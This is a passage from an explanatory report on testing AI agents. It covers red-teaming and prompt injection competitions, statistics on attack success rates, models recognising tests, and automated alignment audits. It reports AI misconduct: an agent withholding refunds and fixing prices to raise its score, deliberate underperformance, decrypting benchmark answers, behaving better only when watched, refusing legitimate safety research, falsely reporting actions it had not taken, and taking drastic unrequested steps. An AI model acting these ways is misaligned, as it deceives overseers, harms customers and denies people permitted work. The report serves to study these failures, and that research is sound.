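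In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic set up a market in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model. The stronger model got better prices, but people with the weaker one did not seem to notice that they had done worse.

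Customer satisfaction is an unreliable way to identify bad agents, because someone whose agent sells their bicycle knows the sale price but not what a better agent would have got. To compare them, a researcher has to have different agents sell the same bicycle, which is easy in a simulation but nearly impossible in a real market.

### Donations as a test of persuasion

Most experiments on persuasion rely on survey answers, which some people may change to please the researcher. People are less likely to give away money for that reason, so a donation is stronger evidence that a conversation had an effect.

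Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations (Hackenburg et al., 2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*). AI also out-persuaded debate champions.

Real donations do not remove every problem that Levitt and List described. They cite an experiment in which people who had never given to certain charities before gave them 60% of the money the experimenters had provided. So the amount people donate in a study may poorly predict what a charity would raise by putting the same chatbot on its website. The comparison between AI and canvassers is probably more reliable than the amount itself, as long as scrutiny affects donations in much the same way for both. But the comparison could also change outside the study, because people can close a chat window more easily than they can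 walk away from a person. Many may also never have the conversation at all, as in the eight-week trial of covert persuasion.

### The score as an incentive

Even a test without money creates incentives, because developers use scores to choose between models and advertise the best scores. They also train models on tasks much like those in benchmarks and reinforce whatever behaviour scores well. If the score differs from what users value, a model can improve on the test in ways users would dislike.

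In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance after a year. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score so far. In one run, the agent promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. It also arranged with competitors to fix prices. Both tactics improved its score, but a real shop that used them would risk losing customers or breaking the law.

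This doesn't show that the same model would cheat real customers, since a real shopkeeper would not normally give it such extreme instructions. But a high score doesn't show that the model would be honest either. The score combines money earned by finding cheap suppliers with money earned by withholding refunds, so two agents with the same balance could treat customers very differently.

Agents can make a test's scoring their goal. In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, concluded after investigating an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Users reward or penalise an agent by coming back, recommending it or cancelling their subscriptions, often weeks after the conversation has ended. A simulated shop could include some of this by giving its customers a memory, so that a customer who never received a refund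 buys her next drink somewhere else.

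## Do prepared attacks predict what determined attackers achieve?

The *Wall Street Journal* reporters who got a PlayStation 5 out of a vending machine set out to make the agent fail, which few ordinary customers do. A tester can learn how an agent handles ordinary customers by collecting a fair sample of their requests, and the average result will apply to next month's customers if they are much like this month's. An attacker, however, searches for a request that works and then reuses it. If an agent resists 990 of 1,000 prepared attacks, its average resistance is 99%, but an attacker who finds one of the other ten may succeed nearly every time. Attackers may also try requests that aren't among the 1,000.

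Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Prepared attacks are fixed in advance, while an adaptive attacker changes approach after seeing how the system responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences. Most had stopped nearly all attacks in earlier tests but failed against adaptive attackers.

### Threat models

A threat model describes the attacker a system has to withstand, including the attacker's goal, access to the system, budget, skill and reward for success. A passenger who wants an undeserved refund from an airline's booking agent has one account, a spare half hour and perhaps $200 to gain. A gang that wants passport numbers may have thousands of accounts, several programmers and months to spend. An agent that withstands the passenger may still fail against the gang.

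*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with an unusually clear threat model. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material an agent will read while working for somebody else, such as an email. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

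The contestants could see the agent's conversation with the user and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But the contestants could not follow up within the same conversation if the agent did not comply at once. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an "upper bound" on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks occur.

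The official attack success rate isn't an upper bound for every attacker, because it counts only attacks that stay hidden. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack stayed hidden in only about half of those, so its official rate was 8.5%. The relevant figure is about 16% for a thief who doesn't mind if the victim finds out afterwards.

Testers can also estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to succeed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, does this for reliably getting a model's help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Getting that help cost under $300 for Grok 4.5 and for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts. A price is easier to interpret than a percentage because readers can compare it with an attacker's likely budget, and almost anyone planning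 a serious attack has $300.

### Counting attempts or campaigns

Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, the results are:

| Attempts | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰ | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ | 63.4% |

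So a developer can truthfully report a 1% attack success rate for a system that most persistent attackers would break.

Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises their chance of success on later attempts, and they can copy one another. Repeated attempts can also all fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent always complies with one forbidden request in a hundred and always refuses the other 99. The average attack success rate is also 1%, but an attacker who wants one of the 99 will still fail after a hundred attempts.

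The competition results suggest that weaknesses cluster in this way. About 0.5% of some 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the 37 scenarios, each would have received about 324, and the formula predicts at least one success in 80% of scenarios. Attackers succeeded in 13 of the 37, or 35%. Contestants chose which scenarios to attack, which explains some of the difference, but the model was probably also much weaker in some scenarios than in others. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at least once in all 37 scenarios.

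Even the per-attempt success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants could try an attack, read the agent's reply and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

### OpenAI's paid testers

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports success both per attempt and per campaign. The OpenAI team trained GPT-5-Mini, a small model, so that when two instructions conflict, it follows the one with more authority. For example, if the developer tells the model to keep a PIN secret, it should not reveal the PIN to a user who asks.

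OpenAI then paid 127 remote workers in the United States, with education ranging from high school to doctorates, to make the models break such rules, revising their attacks as they went. In addition to base pay, they could win bounties. For each system and type of task, OpenAI put $30 per assigned tester into a pot, usually $510 for 17 people, which was shared by everyone who succeeded. A tester who was the only one to succeed took the whole pot, so hard tasks were worth attempting, and sharing a successful attack with a colleague could reduce a tester's bounty.

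In the table, a campaign is one tester's work on one type of task against one system. The monitor is a second copy of the model that checks each reply and blocks any that break the rules.

| System | Campaigns | Average attempts | Success per attempt | Success per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 271 | 33 | 1.5% | 36.2% |
| After training | 265 | 52 | 0.4% | 11.7% |
| After training, with monitor | 268 | 43 | 0.2% | 7.1% |

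The formula for independent attempts gives about 39%, 19% and 8% for the three systems. The first and last are close to what happened, but the second is well above the observed 11.7%, probably because some testers had almost no chance at some tasks, so their extra attempts on those tasks added little.

A company that expects many attackers also needs to know the chance that at least one succeeds, because a single attacker who succeeds and tells others is enough to cause a problem. If each of 17 testers had an independent 11.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower because some tasks are hard for everyone, but it would still be far above 11.7%.

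The training clearly helped. The monitor's benefit is less certain. The fall from 11.7% to 7.1% is a drop from about 31 successful campaigns to 19, which could be chance, and testers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system. But Guo and colleagues also found that the monitor slowed the progress of an AI attacker they trained against the same model.

Against prepared attacks, however, the monitor had seemed to add little to the trained model, so a developer who used only those attacks might have left it out. The trained model also resisted 100% of the attacks in one of OpenAI's fixed sets of prompt injections, up from 44% before training. The human testers had different tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but people could still get the model to break its rules despite its perfect score on the fixed set.

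### Competitions and bug bounties

Prize competitions attract many more attackers than a developer could hire. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes an early one with $37,500 in prizes. Gray Swan, the security company that ran the prompt injection competition, has since paid contestants more than $1 million. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company started a new contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists per-attempt success rates from another contest the following month, ranging from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

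These rates depend on who takes part. In one set of Gray Swan results covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 testers had any success. The top performer in the company's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking the chatbots of 2024, and Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. Models have become harder to break, but a shortage of good attackers would also lower the success rate.

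The date a model enters a contest can also affect how often attacks on it succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest with 44 scenarios in which OpenAI's o3 was added late, after contestants had practised on the other models for weeks. The paper warns that the late entry may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

After their own competition, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. These attacks came from adaptive attackers but were now a prepared list, so comparing the replay with the live contest shows some of what such a list can miss. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in both, with 2.5% of the replayed attacks succeeding. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest model in the live contest, did better than two others in the replay. The attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for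 Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

Whether an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it came from. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81% of the time, while no attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a strong model with attacks that beat weak ones will therefore get a reassuring result, almost regardless of how well the model would resist an attacker who had studied it.

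A similar problem affects comparisons between old and new models. Only 16% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition. It may well be much safer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the replayed attacks included some that people had developed against the older model and none that they had developed against the newer one.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for each flaw they report and usually have no closing date. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). But people report only their successes, so a month without reports could mean that the system is secure or that nobody skilled was trying.

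### When are two success rates comparable?

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate, like the survival rate in a drug trial, as an estimate of an underlying quantity. They say two rates can be compared if the underlying quantities are comparable (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

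Researchers have found studies of attacks that compare success rates measured in different ways, much like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. One study reported 89% success for a new method and 31% for an older one. But for each forbidden request, it collected 392 replies with the new method and kept the most promising, while it collected only one with the older method. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the comparison can't show whether the new method is better.

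Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of a set of unaltered requests to Llama 2, an old model from Meta, 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another study had reported an 88% success rate for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model. Different judges scored the replies in the two studies, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the best method's apparent success could have come from repetition.

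An attack success rate can be an invalid measure of danger if some of the test requests are harmless. One set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering it isn't dangerous, but it raises a model's attack success rate.

It can also fail because of the judge, which is often another language model. If the true success rate is a, the judge recognises a share t of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, then on average

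measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks truly succeed 50% of the time, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This could happen if the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first system and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, while on the second it recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

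The prompt injection competition meets these standards fairly well. Contestants attacked models identified only by random names, most models faced 130 to 160 people, and the same checks applied to every model. A comparison with Gray Swan's contest in November 2026 would be much weaker, because the attackers, goals and scenarios all differed.

### Do real offenders resemble paid testers?

The best evidence about actual attackers comes from developers' reports of misuse. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. That November, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 targets and had got into a few.

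Their aims differed from a contestant's. A contestant wins by getting a model to break a rule, even if the result is useless, while a thief needs data that somebody will pay for. In this respect, contests overstate the danger. But a thief can also benefit from help that breaks no rule when each request is judged separately, and a contest would not count that help.

Attackers vary in skill at least as much as testers do. The August report also described a person who sold ransomware and seemed unable to write it without Claude's help. Someone like that may be less capable than the average contestant, while a state can employ people more skilled than the winner.

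Persistence is harder to compare. OpenAI's testers averaged between 33 and 52 attempts for a share of about $510, and an attacker hoping for a $500,000 ransom has reason to try for much longer. But a real attacker who keeps failing may lose an account or attract the police, and testers don't face those risks. As Dziemian and colleagues point out, real attackers also know less about their target than the contestants did.

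Developers can report only the misuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. The reports prove that capable and determined offenders exist, but they can't show how many people tried the same thing and gave up. Without that number, we can't calculate a success rate to compare with a contest's.

### Worst-case tests and forecasts

Many security testers give a strong attacker every advantage, and would say they never meant to forecast how often attacks succeed. If that attacker succeeds, the developer has a flaw to fix, and if not, weaker attackers should fail too, however many there are. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" but criticise comparisons of attack success rates.

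Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 takes this approach when it reports that the company has found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" (a jailbreak is a way past a model's safeguards). This is more useful than an average when a single success could be catastrophic. But it puts a limit on the risk only if the testers were at least as skilled, informed and persistent as later attackers, and if they tested the system that people will use. A later section covers the statistical question of how much can be concluded from a search that finds nothing.

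For smaller harms, a developer often needs a forecast. Suppose an airline's agent serves 100,000 customers a month, one in 500 tries to get an undeserved refund, 12% of those succeed, and each refund costs $40. The airline loses $960 a month, which is probably less than it would cost to make the agent suspicious of everyone. Red teaming can help estimate the 12%, but the airline has to learn from its own customers how many of them try. That number may change quickly once somebody posts a successful attack online.

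## Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

The tests described so far are more informative if the model treats them like ordinary work, but many recent models can recognise that they are probably being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and they worry that a model might behave well during the test and worse afterwards.

Recognising a test can mean different things. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked, or it may remark in its reasoning, unprompted, that something looks like a test. Neither makes a test result wrong unless it also changes how the model behaves.

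### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Suppose a simulated customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund after a death in the family, and the agent notes in its reasoning that the story sounds made up for a test. If the agent would apply the fare rules the same way to a real customer, the test result is still accurate. But if its suspicion makes it stricter, the airline will pay more refunds than the test results suggested.

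Researchers check whether a model can recognise a test by showing it a transcript and asking whether it came from a test, or by showing it two and asking which one did. To see whether the model says so unprompted, they have another model search its reasoning and replies for remarks about tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats what the search finds as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking probably gives something closer to an upper bound, since the question makes the model look for clues it may have ignored while working.

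To measure a change in behaviour, researchers have to compare the same tasks under two sets of conditions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the quantity in their title as

evaluation differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

In their invented example, a model schemes against its users in 5% of test cases, and its developer claims that it will scheme in at most 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 points, the model schemes in 25% of real cases, so the claim is false even though the model passed the test. They also prove that an average score can't reveal the differential. On an even mix of test-like and realistic cases, a model that behaves well in all of the test-like cases and none of the realistic ones scores 50%, the same as a model that behaves well in half of each.

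A difference in behaviour doesn't prove that the model recognised a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute study in which sycophancy scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. To show that test awareness is the cause, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same.

Models that recognise a test and act on it don't always behave better. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, the model recognised it because the questions were extremely specific. Treating these answers as evidence of skill at web research would have meant overestimating the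 model.

### How easily models spot a test

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in traditional tests and in real ChatGPT conversations. The tests included coding and maths benchmarks as well as alignment tests, which look for deception and cheating. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and decided whether it came from a test. Other monitors read the model's reasoning.

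| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Model reasons about oversight | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests. The detector relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real conversations seemed to come largely from users trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

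A model that behaved well only when it could detect a test would pass nearly all of these tests and could misbehave in about 95% of real conversations. But a model's ability to detect tests is a poor guide to how often it thinks about being tested. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 62 to 76% of transcripts from the alignment tests and much less often in some of the ordinary benchmarks, although the detector recognised almost all of both as tests.

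In a post from March 2026, OpenAI researchers call reasoning about scoring or oversight "metagaming". A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test. In one of their examples, a model told not to use code considers using it anyway, then decides against it because a monitor might see. Such reasoning would also be a problem in real use, because the model might break the rule whenever it thought nobody was watching.

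Williams and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 the openings of past ChatGPT conversations and had it write the next reply. All three measures were then within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use. This suggests that the model was responding to clues in how testers write their tests, and that real users' messages lack most of them.

### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

A model can become more likely to say it is being tested even if no one intends this. OpenAI's researchers examined a stage in the training of o3, an older model, that was meant only to improve its abilities. Over that stage, the share of alignment-test transcripts in which o3 said it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment tests.

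Models can also come to reason less about oversight for reasons that are hard to interpret. One of OpenAI's tests gives the model a reason to falsify a log. Between an earlier training stage and the model's release, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of transcripts, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention oversight.

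Anthropic has tried to get around this problem by reading the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers then took descriptions from 50 random points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing test awareness if any description referred to a test.

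Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in 16% of cases in a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding. The figure was under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. In the destructive-coding test, the model never said that it thought it was being tested.

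Nobody can directly verify whether the model recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether these readings moved in the expected direction. When they artificially strengthened or weakened the model's internal signs of being in a test, the readings rose or fell accordingly. They also reworded test questions to sound like real requests, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from somebody with puzzling lab results. The readings then fell or stayed the same on all 11 tests.

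But 26% doesn't mean the model recognised the test 26% of the time. The choice of 50 points is arbitrary, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the readings showed less awareness than the model expressed in words, apparently because the random points missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare tests or conditions.

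### Automated audits and the latest models

Test recognition matters most for automated audits, which developers now use to look for misbehaviour before releasing a model. One language model, the auditor, receives a short instruction about what to investigate, such as whether the model under test (the target) will sabotage a competitor under pressure. The auditor writes a scenario, the user's messages and fake results for any tools the target uses. Another model then scores the transcript. Developers can try thousands of situations this way without putting anyone at risk, but the target sees only what the auditor has made up.

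Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls its automated audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test and reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model. Those scores are harder to interpret because the model may have acted differently when it recognised a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures on this from the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had a judge examine readings of the model's internal activity and decide whether it had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

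This measure comes closer to measuring a change in behaviour than the others, but cheema objects that the card gives almost no information about the direction or size of the change. Recognising a possible test could lead a model to refuse a harmful request, or to comply because nobody appears to be at risk. To illustrate roughly, suppose recognition prevented all misbehaviour in that 43% of transcripts and the other 57% were a fair sample. The real rate of misbehaviour would then be about 1.75 times the measured rate (1 / 0.57). It would be higher still if the scenarios most likely to produce misbehaviour are also the easiest to recognise.

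Anthropic has at times decided that a test was too recognisable to use. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaves out the full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often written that the scenarios looked like tests, and Anthropic suspected that it had also recognised them when it didn't mention it.

With Anthropic's 2026 models, a model's silence about a test became weaker evidence that it hadn't noticed the test. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, though with only modest effects on its behaviour. That month, Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being tested and did not always voice it. By September, Anthropic had found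 that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what appears in its visible reasoning.

### What happens when researchers change a model's awareness

Vishwarupe and colleagues recount that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, altered models' reasoning directly. Models covertly misbehaved more when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being in a test, and less when they added it. OpenAI also concluded that o3's remarks about tests influenced how often it misbehaved.

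This is good evidence that awareness of a test affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves. But a passage about being in a test may also mention rules and honesty, so editing it could change more than the model's awareness. Editing also can't remove recognition that the model never put into words.

OpenAI and Apollo also trained models not to scheme, which reduced covert behaviour but made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests better rather than behaving better in general.

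Recognising a test does not always make a model look safer. In another OpenAI test, o3 learned that a high score would prevent its deployment. Between the training stage described above and release, the share of transcripts in which it reasoned about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share in which it misbehaved by deliberately doing badly rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A model can also misjudge what a test rewards. It might recognise that it is being tested on dangerous instructions but conclude that the right answer is to obey them, when the test rewards refusal.

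Since the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's system cards have included experiments that alter a model's internal activity. For Claude Opus 4.6, researchers recorded the model's activations on pairs of prompts, one indicating that the model was being tested and the other that it was not. They used the difference between the activations to find a direction associated with awareness of being tested, then weakened that direction while the model worked. As a control, they did the same with directions from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

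One of the four awareness directions tested clearly changed behaviour in automated audits. When it was weakened, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more, mostly by cooperating with harmful requests from users or harmful standing instructions. The control directions had much smaller effects. Even with the awareness direction weakened, the model misbehaved less than an unaltered Claude Sonnet 4.5.

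In other tests, the intervention made no noticeable difference. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage, framing people for crimes, sycophancy and cooperation in deceiving users all stayed near zero. Scores on biology questions didn't change significantly either, so there was no sign in this experiment that the model was hiding its knowledge.

The results near zero are reassuring but not conclusive, because the intervention may have left some recognition in place. Anthropic could not make the intervention much stronger, because the model began to produce garbled or strange text. The increase in the audits could also have occurred because treating a request as a possible test is part of how the model detects misuse. If so, the model would treat a real criminal's request the same way. Weakening this response would then make the model less safe than it is in real use, and the experiment would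 overstate the bias.

A simpler experiment on a newer model had a larger effect. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a November post on the forum LessWrong, describes a honeypot, a test that offers the model a tempting chance to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

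peralice calls the work very tentative. The result comes from one honeypot, and peralice picked that line because it had been the most telling change in an earlier experiment. Telling a model that somebody is measuring its behaviour might also work as an instruction to behave. But Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the other honeypots either, while it did cheat on a standard programming task with a flawed scoring method. A developer who used only honeypots could easily think the model more honest than it is.

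### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A model can recognise a test because the tools return implausible results, or because the situation rarely arises. Testers can fix the first problem by improving the simulation but may be unable to fix the second. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two causes.

The UK AI Security Institute team started with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised the task in each record, and an auditor then recreated the tasks in an environment that imitated Claude Code's instructions and tools. Finally, the team used the same environment for invented scenarios in which the model being tested worked at an AI company and could sabotage safety research.

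| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| Recreated staff tasks | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage scenarios | High-stakes | Simulated |

If models can tell real staff sessions from recreated ones, they must be detecting something artificial in the simulation, because the tasks are the same. If they recognise only the sabotage scenarios as tests, the task itself is more likely what they are detecting.

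The models could barely distinguish the recreated sessions from the real ones. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. All of them still picked out the sabotage scenarios, often explaining that these were more sensitive than ordinary coding work. In those scenarios, the models mentioned that they might be in a test less often in the improved environment than in Petri, the open-source auditing tool on which the team had built it. But when they reasoned before answering, Opus 4.5 still mentioned the possibility in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%.

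Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, because a model facing the same task in real use would be just as suspicious. That is reasonable for a single decision, but a model deployed at an AI company for weeks could gather evidence that its work was real, which it couldn't do in a short simulation.

The team found no sabotage, but Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. One anecdote suggests this also happens outside the test. During the project, Sonnet 4.5 refused to help the researchers format descriptions of their scenarios because doing so would assist research on deception.

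### Making audits more realistic

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed two ways to improve Petri's audits. The first uses the target's own judgement of what looks real. Each time the auditor is about to send a message or a tool result, the following happens:

1. The auditor drafts its next action.
2. A copy of the target criticises the draft and explains how to make the conversation look more like real use.
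3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions, and the more realistic one goes forward to the next round.

In the main experiments, the auditor wrote four drafts, revised each one twice, and then chose between the four resulting versions in a knockout tournament. The target model saw only the winning version.

The second method is for coding agents. The researchers ran the target inside a real coding scaffold, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, instead of imitating one, and intercepted the messages going in and out. The target therefore received the scaffold's real instructions and tool descriptions, while the auditor still controlled the situation.

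To measure realism, the team showed the target pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one real, and asked it to rank them by realism. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the target ranked the audit higher, so 50% would mean that audits seemed as realistic as real transcripts. The table gives win rates for the critique method.

| Target | Ordinary audit | With critique and revision |
|---|---|---|
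| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In separate coding audits, the real scaffold raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. Gains for the other three targets were too small to rule out chance. Combining the two methods gave the highest win rate for every target, but GPT-5.5 still reached only 9%.

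Some of the remaining gap comes from the dramatic tasks in these audits. To remove that cause, the team started audits with the first messages from 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither method alone reached a win rate of 20%. In the institute's similar comparison, Opus 4.5's 62% accuracy corresponds to a win rate of 38%. Newer models may be better at noticing simulated environments, although the two comparisons used different transcripts and questions. Staying closer to real sessions seems to help, since Williams and colleagues reached 49.5% by simulating only the final turn of real coding sessions.

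More realistic audits found different kinds of misbehaviour, but not consistently more or less of it. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for the two Claude models and Gemini but fell for GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator. The auditor provoked these steps with scenarios that combined documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and no human within reach. The realistic audits did not use this combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead.

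Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm in an ordinary audit was explicit. In the realistic versions, the harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, and the model often went along with it even after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it hadn't performed, or skipped required approvals during long tasks. A developer that used only the ordinary audits might have missed these failures.

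More realistic tests can also lower the apparent risk. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. Because the study changed both the realism and the nudges, the result could mean that the original tests exaggerated the danger, or that the new ones gave the agents little reason to sabotage anything.

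The critique method has a similar weakness, because the easiest way to make an audit look real is often to remove the unusual situation it was meant to test. As realism rose, audits drifted from their original instructions. A judge's score for how well GPT-5.5's audits followed those instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cause was GPT-5.5's feedback, which took the audit's purpose into account in about 9% of critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When the team had Opus 4.8 write the critiques instead, the audits kept to their purpose. Realism also improved among audits that stayed close to their instructions, so drift doesn't explain all of the gains.

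The method is expensive, so the team tested whether a longer ordinary audit would be better value. At similar cost, an auditor with 235 turns instead of 30 could go back and try several approaches. Its most successful attempts drew out more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits, but they looked much less real. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore recommend the longer audit for finding as many faults as possible in current models, which they think rarely game tests. They recommend the realistic audits when testers suspect that a model is behaving well because it has recognised the test.

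## Can past conversations predict how a new model will behave after release?

A developer whose product is already in use has records of what real users wrote, so it doesn't need to invent realistic ones. OpenAI replays these conversations with a new model to estimate how often the model will misbehave after release, a method it calls deployment simulation. One advantage is that GPT-5.2 seldom identified the replays as tests, but the main one is that the developer can check the forecast after release.

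### Replaying a conversation

Suppose a ChatGPT user asks which of two fridges is cheaper to run, gets an answer, and then asks what each would cost over ten years. Williams and colleagues would use this conversation as follows:

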